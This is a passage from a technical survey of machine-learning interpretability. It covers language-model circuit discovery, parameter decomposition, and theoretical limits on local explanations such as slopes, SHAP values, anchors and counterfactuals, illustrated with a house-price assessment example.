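Different tasks used mostly the same blocks, which makes the high figure less impressive. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but varied too much between examples to describe a task as a whole. The circuits also depended heavily on the method used to find them. Two methods found circuits for the same task that had less in common than the circuits one of those methods found for different tasks.

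Averages can hide separate mechanisms, as they do in partial dependence curves. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object was in which box. They scored each circuit by how much of the model's performance it reproduced on its own, where 1 is a full match. The circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, while the circuit found from addition alone scored 0.92 and −0.17. The mixed circuit had combined two mechanisms, which could not be seen from its high scores.

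Rai and colleagues then compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as questions about the first and the eighth object. Each variant's circuit worked for the other in only 43 pairs. To address this, they cluster the examples by the scores of the connections inside the model before looking for circuits, which essentially applies SpRAy to language models.

Circuits that look different can also do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models that had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. Circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but they worked almost equally well when exchanged. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups of tokens recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The test did detect real differences in small models that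 the researchers had trained to follow two different rules.

A better test than comparing lists of parts alone is therefore to apply a circuit found on one set of inputs to another set and measure the error, as with a stored MAPLE explanation.

*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies the tendency of language models to favour words that have already appeared in the prompt, and finds that local and global results agree. Of the 80 attention heads in the global circuit, 75 also appeared in at least one circuit from a narrower search. Some of this overlap could be due to chance, because there were many narrow searches. The global circuit also shared about 40 heads on average with circuits for broad families of relations, which is stronger evidence because chance would give about six. Heads that the narrow searches frequently found also had a large effect on the output,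 while heads they rarely found had almost none.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found a weaker pattern in attribution graphs for single concepts, such as toxicity. Across 100 prompts, the graphs differed at the edges, but the most informative features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. However, if a random feature appears in 1 per cent of graphs, a feature that appears 21 times as often is still in only 21 per cent of them.

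### Parameter components: explanations meant to add up

If blocks are too coarse to explain a task and neurons too fine, a different unit may work better. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide up the model's weights instead of its activations. They aim to find pieces whose roles in single predictions add up to an account of the whole model.

They write each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple matrices, plus a small remainder:

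$$W\approx\sum_c U_cV_c^{\top}.$$

Each term is a subcomponent that responds to one pattern, $V_c$, in the incoming activity and writes another, $U_c$, to the output. A parameter component is a group of subcomponents, possibly from several matrices, that work together. The researchers mostly analysed subcomponents individually, because they were already interpretable.

A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each prediction, from 0 to 1. Removing or weakening subcomponents with an importance of 0 should leave the model's output about the same, but those with an importance of 1 have to stay. Training favours solutions with as few important subcomponents as possible. In a language model with 67 million parameters, about 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and 205 of them were important for a typical token.

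It would be easier to remove all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at once and check that the output stayed the same, but this test can miss subcomponents whose effects cancel out. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both look unimportant, but removing only one changes the score by 5.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which someone invents a separate component for every training input, designed to reproduce the model's output on that input alone. Each local explanation would be perfect if all the other components were absent. Together, the components would form a lookup table that doesn't explain how the model works or predict what it would do with a new input.

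The method therefore requires the output to survive the removal of unimportant subcomponents in any combination. There are far too many combinations to try, so during training an adversarial search looks for the ones that do the most damage. If the components pass, explanations of single inputs can be merged. Suppose the components in $S_1$ explain the output $f$ on input $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ explain it on $x_2$. The combined set should then work for both:

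$$f(x_1\mid S_1)\approx f(x_1\mid S_1\cup S_2),\qquad f(x_2\mid S_2)\approx f(x_2\mid S_1\cup S_2).$$

The lookup table fails this test, because the component for $x_2$ would interfere with the output for $x_1$.

For one prompt, a graph of 14 subcomponents correctly predicted a closing bracket when the researchers removed everything else, but it failed completely under adversarial removal. For a similar prompt, a graph built to withstand adversarial removal had 162 subcomponents. The smaller graph is easier to read, but researchers could not safely combine it with other explanations.

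The full decomposition is only partly robust. The table shows how far the model's predictions moved from the original, measured by KL divergence (zero means no change), as the adversary searched for longer.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how robust an explanation must be to removing parts of the model. With too little robustness, local explanations won't add up to a global one. But requiring complete robustness could rule out good explanations, because an adversary can choose removals that combine tiny, random effects from parts that normally play no role. The researchers suggest requiring robustness only to removals that someone might want to make.

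One experiment tested whether a subcomponent's role holds beyond the examples used to identify it. The researchers found a subcomponent active on the first character of emoticons and edited it by hand so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. For comparison, they fine-tuned small add-ons to the same matrix. The edit disturbed the model's behaviour on unrelated text less than an add-on trained on ten examples, but more than one trained on 947. This suggests that the subcomponent's role was fairly specific, although the researchers admit they chose an unusually favourable case.

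They are unsure whether the current decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations of single inputs into a global one. A direct test would be to merge the explanations of randomly chosen pairs of prompts, then of larger groups, and measure how much the predictions change. This is much milder than an adversarial search, so the decomposition might pass despite the figures in the table.

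## What local explanations can and cannot establish

Every check described so far tests an explanation at a limited number of inputs. An assessor's office can vary the lot size, sample a box around a house or compare its neighbours, but the model could behave differently at an input nobody tried. Several theorems limit what anyone can still conclude from a local explanation, and these limits depend largely on what the reader already knows about the model.

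### Which models does an explanation rule out?

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Günther and colleagues treat an explanation as a way of ruling out models. Suppose the owner of house 2 knows only that the model $f$ belongs to some class $\mathcal F$, such as all decision trees. The office then reveals the prediction for the house, $x_0$. The models that remain possible are

$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F:\ g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}.$$

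If the office adds an explanation $\mathcal E(f,x_0)$, such as a slope of $100 per square foot, the set shrinks to

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}:\ \mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}.$$

Almost any explanation rules out some models, but that can be worthless. The exact slope of a decision tree is zero at nearly every input, so learning that it is zero at house 2 rules out only the trees with a split at exactly that house's feature values. The definition is therefore based on whether the explanation limits the predictions for other inputs. An explanation is informative if, for large enough $n$, there is some chance that the models in $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ cannot produce every combination of prices that the models in $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ could give to $n$ other houses drawn at random. It is uninformative if they can always produce every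 such combination.

An explanation can be perfectly faithful and still fail this test, as when it merely repeats the prediction and so rules nothing out. What the owner already knows also matters. If the owner knows that the model is linear, an explanation that gives the slopes lets them work out all the other predictions from a single one, but it adds nothing if they already knew the slopes.

### Four kinds of explanation

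The table gives the main results. A counterfactual is an input that gets a different decision, such as a changed version of a refused loan application that the lender would accept.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Exact slopes | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on steepness; all polynomials | Functions with limits on steepness and on how fast the slopes change; polynomials of limited degree and coefficients |
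| SHAP values | Trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | Trees up to a known depth |
| Anchors with less than 100 per cent precision | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a known depth |
| Counterfactuals that may not be the closest | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions | Trees up to a known depth; functions with a known limit on steepness, if the explanation includes the counterfactual's score |

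The proof for slopes works by changing the model over a tiny range of inputs. Take a model that uses only living area, $s$, and has a slope of zero at house 2 (1,629 square feet). Suppose the closest house in the sample is 5 square feet larger. Now add $\sin(100(s-1629))$ dollars to the model's predictions, fading this term to zero within 5 square feet of house 2. The slope at house 2 rises from zero to $100 per square foot, but no prediction changes by more than a dollar, and those for the sampled houses don't change at all. The model could therefore have any slope at house 2, whatever prices it predicts for the other sampled houses.

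A limit on how fast the slope changes prevents this, because a slope of $100 must then persist for some distance. A limit on steepness alone is not enough, because the slope can still change quickly.

SHAP values are harder to analyse because they depend on predictions far from the house, for inputs that combine some of its feature values with values from other houses. Apart from the average prediction, they depend only on predictions for inputs that share at least one exact value with the house. If the features are continuous, a randomly drawn house almost never shares one. A deep enough tree can therefore give the sampled houses any prices without changing the SHAP values, as long as it keeps its predictions wherever a value matches and adjusts others elsewhere to restore the average.

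Limiting the tree's depth removes this freedom. Suppose a homeowner knows that the model is a tree with one split. It predicts $200,000 for their house, with a SHAP value of $20,000 for living area and zero for everything else, so the average prediction must be $180,000. If the owner learns that another house gets $150,000, then 40 per cent of houses must get that prediction, because $0.6\times200{,}000+0.4\times150{,}000=180{,}000$. The owner's house is larger than 70 per cent of the others, so the houses that get $150,000 must be the smallest 40 per cent, and the rest get $200,000.

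Such a limit is less useful for realistic models. An ensemble of 100 trees, each of depth 6, is equivalent to a single tree of depth up to 600. The proof for trees of depth $K$ uses a sample large enough to occupy all $2^K$ leaves, so for this ensemble it could need $2^{600}$ houses, far more than any county has. The negative result for SHAP also does not fully match real housing data, because it assumes continuous features, while thousands of houses share a neighbourhood code or a number of bathrooms.

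### Exceptions, and why more explanations may not help

Two kinds of explanation are informative even for trees of unlimited depth. A perfect anchor, with 100 per cent precision, guarantees the same decision throughout its region. The closest possible counterfactual guarantees the same decision at every shorter distance. Such a guarantee would show the owner of the 9,900-square-foot lot how far the lot's features can change before the model puts the property in a higher price band.

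Sampling cannot confirm that an anchor has no exceptions, and practical searches for counterfactuals aren't guaranteed to find the closest one. Searching along one feature at a time doesn't provide that guarantee either, because it covers only a few lines through the input, and other inputs almost never fall exactly on them.

This last result also shows that the definition does not fit some users' needs. An owner who plans to enlarge the lot and change nothing else needs to know only how the prediction changes along one of those lines. The house's own ICE curve for lot size shows this exactly, even if it reveals nothing about other houses.

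Günther and colleagues prove that if a single explanation is uninformative for one of the classes in the table, any finite number of explanations is also uninformative for that class. They do this by slightly changing the model around every explained input, rather than around just one.

Overlapping anchors are an exception. Suppose one anchor covers 10 per cent of all houses with 90 per cent precision, so it fails on 1 per cent of all houses. A second anchor for the same decision lies inside the first and covers 8 per cent of all houses with 87.5 per cent precision, so it also fails on 1 per cent. All the first anchor's failures therefore lie inside the second, and the 2 per cent of houses covered only by the first form a perfect anchor.

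The negative results are less discouraging than they sound, because the definition requires certainty. If 20 randomly chosen houses satisfy an anchor with 95 per cent precision, some deep tree gives all 20 the opposite decision, so the definition counts this as possible. But for a model fixed before the houses were drawn, the probability is $0.05^{20}$, about one in $10^{26}$. Most users would be happy to rule that out. Günther and colleagues leave high-probability conclusions to future research.

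The positive results are weak in a similar way. An explanation counts as informative if it restricts predictions in at least one area, however small, where a random input could fall. The paper therefore calls informativeness necessary for a useful explanation, but not sufficient.

### How much data an audit needs

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study conclusions that hold with high probability. Their auditor cannot run the model and sees only its decisions and explanations for a random sample of inputs. Homeowners who pooled their letters from the assessor's office would be in this position.

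Two quantities describe an explanation whose simple function $g_x$ imitates the model's yes-or-no decisions within a region $R_x$:

$$\text{local loss}=\Pr\bigl[g_x(x')\ne f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\bigr],\qquad \text{local mass}=\Pr\bigl[x'\in R_x\bigr].$$

The local loss is the explanation's error rate inside its region, and the local mass is the share of all inputs in that region. A region containing only the input being explained gives a loss of zero but no new information. If the region contained every input, the simple function could replace the model.

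The auditor chooses an acceptable local loss and estimates the share of inputs whose explanations exceed it. This is more useful than an average loss, which can be the same for a few terrible explanations as for many mediocre ones. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the data needed for this estimate grow roughly as $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest local mass. With much less data, every auditor has at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong answer for some combination of model and explanations. With somewhat more, the auditor can simply use part of the sample to test the explanations given for the rest.

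Only inputs inside a region can test its explanation. If a region contains 1 per cent of all houses, a sample of 2,000 will include about 20 houses from it. If the region contains 0.01 per cent, getting 20 houses from it takes a sample of about 200,000. Pooling weak evidence from many regions doesn't always help. The proof constructs models that the auditor cannot tell apart until some regions contain enough sampled inputs.

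Anchors on tabular data can cover regions large enough to audit. For an anchor with the average coverage found for boosted trees, an auditor would need about 350 lending cases, or 2,100 cases on released prisoners, to get 100 in its region. However, the theorem depends on the size of the smallest region, which can't be determined from the average.

*Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) supports the negative result for anchors in a different mathematical setting. There, tiny regions correspond to a graph with a large independence number, that is, a graph with many points, no two of which are linked.

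### Three spheres

An artificial example shows how small the regions may have to be. The inputs lie on three spheres with the same centre, a third of them on each. The middle sphere has a radius of 1, and the other two are very slightly smaller and larger. The model outputs $-1$ on the middle sphere and $+1$ on the other two. A local linear explanation consists of a ball containing the input and a flat boundary that separates the two outputs inside it. For an input on the outer sphere, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg state that either

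$$\text{local loss}\ \ge\ \tfrac16\qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{local mass}\ \le\ 3^{\,1-d},$$

where $d$ is the number of features.

With 10 features, an explanation that is wrong for less than a sixth of its region can cover at most $3^{-9}$ of the data, which is one input in 19,683, or about 0.005 per cent. A sample of 10,000 inputs would have, on average, half an input in a region of that size, and an average of 20 would require almost 400,000 inputs. Each additional feature divides the limit by three.

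Because the spheres curve and the boundary is flat, the boundary can pass between two of the spheres only along a narrow strip. Elsewhere, a point on the middle sphere and the point directly outside it are on the same side of the boundary, so the explanation gets one of them wrong.

One step in the published proof uses an incorrect bound, that a cap extending 60 degrees from its centre contains at most $3^{-9}$ of a sphere in ten dimensions. The true share is about 6 per cent. The limit still holds for ten features, because the spheres are so close together that a flat boundary also fails on much smaller caps.

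The example is deliberately extreme. With ten features, the gap between the middle and outer spheres is about three millionths of the radius, and nothing suggests that house prices behave like this. The example shows that accurate linear explanations can require tiny regions even when the model is easy to describe, but it does not show how often this happens. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect the problem to be common with images and accept that anchors can be auditable on tabular data with few features.

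The bound also doesn't apply to an auditor who can choose the inputs. An assessor's office can run its model on as many invented inputs as it likes inside even the smallest region, provided those inputs resemble real houses. The homeowners can't do this, so they would need an independent auditor with access to the model, the remedy Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider most promising.

### Can a global check supply the missing limit?

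Local explanations can be useful, and Günther and colleagues don't conclude otherwise. When someone is exploring data or debugging a model, an explanation can suggest what to test next, and a false lead does little harm. The risk is greater when someone relies on the explanation itself, for example in an appeal against a tax valuation.

They also show that an explanation can become informative if it comes with a limit on the model's complexity. The limit need not cover the whole model. For slopes, it is enough to give a radius $r$ and a rate $\delta$ such that, within $r$ of the input, the slopes change by at most $\delta$ per unit of distance. The prediction at any input $x$ within that radius then satisfies

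$$\bigl|f(x)-f(x_0)-\nabla f(x_0)^{\top}(x-x_0)\bigr|\ \le\ \tfrac{\delta}{2}\,\lVert x-x_0\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose the slope at house 2 is $100 per square foot and changes by at most 10 cents for each extra square foot, up to 200 extra square feet. A 200-square-foot extension then adds $20,000 to the predicted price, give or take $2,000. Without a limit on how fast the slope changes, we can't use the slope alone to bound the extension's effect on the predicted price.

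A global check might supply such a limit. If a map of the model's regions shows no jump within 200 square feet of the house, the office could publish that distance with the slope. This is an inference from the theorems, since Günther and colleagues do not study global checks. The limit holds only if the map is right, and a check on finite data cannot guarantee that, because the sine wave in the proof for slopes could go undetected between the points that the office tested.

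If the explanation holds for every input in a large random sample within the stated distance, it probably fails for very few inputs there. That evidence may be good enough for a homeowner, as long as the office describes it as a test result and gives the range it covers.

For a tree ensemble, the office can sometimes do better by reading the lot-size thresholds from the model itself. If a house's other features are held fixed, the prediction can change only at those thresholds, so running the model once between each neighbouring pair gives the complete curve without missing any jumps. This guarantee covers only one feature at a time. Checking every combination of five features with 100 thresholds each would take over ten billion runs.

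### Why some global explanations are easier to compute

It might seem that explaining a whole model must be harder than explaining one prediction. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, show that for one type of explanation the reverse is true. They look for a small set of features $S$ that is usually enough to determine the model's decision. For a single input $x$, the set's value is the probability that another input $z$ with the same values of those features gets the same decision:

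$$v_x(S)=\Pr\bigl[f(z)=f(x)\mid z_S=x_S\bigr].$$

The global value is the average of $v_x(S)$ over all inputs. In both cases, the aim is to find a set of features whose value reaches a chosen threshold, but would fall below it if any feature were removed.

Suppose a model labels a house "standard" if it has both a private well and a septic tank, or neither. A tenth of houses have a well and a tenth have a septic tank, independently of each other. The table gives the values for one house that has both and the average over all houses.

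| Features known | House with both | Average over all houses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 70% |
| Well only | 10% | 82% |
| Well and septic tank | 100% | 100% |

With a threshold of 80 per cent, a simple search starts with both features and tries to drop one. For the house that has both, dropping either lowers the value to 10 per cent, so the search stops and returns both. But the empty set reaches 82 per cent, so neither feature was needed. This cannot happen with the global value, because learning another feature never lowers it. If no single feature can be dropped, no group can be either, so the simple search is correct.

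Bassan and colleagues show that, for any model that runs reasonably fast, this search finds a global set on a fixed dataset in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. For neural networks and tree ensembles, no polynomial-time method can find the local version in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The local problem is hard even for a single decision tree with independent features.

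The contrast between global and local explanations is sharper when the goal is the smallest possible set of features. If the features are independent, a similar search finds a global set whose size is within a known factor of the smallest. No polynomial-time method can guarantee any such factor for the local version, again unless P = NP.

Koriche and Bounia (2026) object in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* that a fixed dataset covers only a tiny part of the input space when there are many features. A set of features that works on the dataset may miss interactions that appear elsewhere. Their method runs the model on new inputs and splits its output into separate effects and interactions, much as functional ANOVA does. It then keeps the largest of these and picks the best set of at most $k$ features. With high probability, the set's global value is within $\epsilon$ of the best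 possible. In their tests on neural networks, the method found the best set more often than a simple search, especially for larger $k$.

The running time grows with $(ck/\epsilon)^k$, where $c$ is the largest number of values a feature can take. With four values per feature and $\epsilon=0.1$, this factor is about 1.7 million for three features and 320 billion for five, so the guarantee is practical only for short explanations. Koriche and Bounia also assume that the features are independent and that every combination can occur. House data violate both assumptions, since large houses tend to be on large lots.

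The global explanations here are only lists of features, without slopes or thresholds, so these results don't mean that a full account of a model is easier to compute than a local one. An office could use such a list to decide which features to check for jumps, but the list wouldn't show where the jumps are. An average can also be high despite failures for a small group of houses. The hardness results don't imply that LIME or MAPLE is slow, because neither guarantees a set from which no feature can be removed.

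### Averaging SHAP values to drop a feature

Many researchers build a global explanation from local ones by averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values over the data, then discard features with a low average. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) proves that a model can depend on a feature even if that feature's SHAP value is zero for every input in the data.

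Their counterexample uses inputs arranged in a ring. A simpler version has two features, lot size and living area, each small, average or large. A quarter of houses have a large lot, a quarter a small lot, a quarter a large living area and a quarter a small living area. The other feature is always average. The table shows how much the model adds to a base price.

| | Average living area | Small or large living area |
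|---|---|---|
| Large lot | +$10,000 | −$30,000 (no such houses) |
| Average lot | $0 (no such houses) | $0 |
| Small lot | −$10,000 | +$30,000 (no such houses) |

Lot size changes the price of a house with an average living area by up to $20,000, yet its SHAP value for such a house can be zero. When the lot is large and SHAP reveals the lot size first, it averages over all living areas, half of which are average and half not, so the expected addition falls from $0 to −$10,000. If it reveals the living area first, the expected addition stays at $0, and revealing the lot size then raises it to $10,000. The two changes cancel, so the SHAP value is zero. The same happens for small lots, and average lots also get zero.

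SHAP runs the model on combinations of feature values that no real house has, and the predictions for these combinations can cancel a real effect. Günther and colleagues use the same fact to show that SHAP values can be uninformative when the data fill only part of the input space.

As a simple remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values, so that the average also includes the invented combinations. In the example, a quarter of the shuffled houses combine an unusual lot with an unusual living area, and lot size gets a SHAP value of $20,000 or −$20,000 for each of them. The average absolute value rises from zero to $5,000, so an analyst would not discard the feature.

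A feature is provably safe to discard if its SHAP value is zero for every possible combination of feature values. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1 and the average is at most $\epsilon$, some function that ignores the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below $d^2\epsilon$. A similar bound, with an extra term for sampling error, covers KernelSHAP, the approximation most people use.

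The bound is loose. With ten features and an average of 0.001, it allows a mean squared error of 0.1, or a typical error of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. To guarantee a typical error below 0.1, the average would have to be below 0.0001. The bound applies to the shuffled data, so if real houses make up only a small part of the shuffled combinations, the error on real houses could be much larger.

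Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer the shuffling as a safeguard for people who already use SHAP to select features, but they don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for this. An assessor's office can instead use LOCO, which compares the model's errors with and without a feature. The office should check the errors for small groups separately, because a feature that matters only in one planning zone may barely affect the total error.
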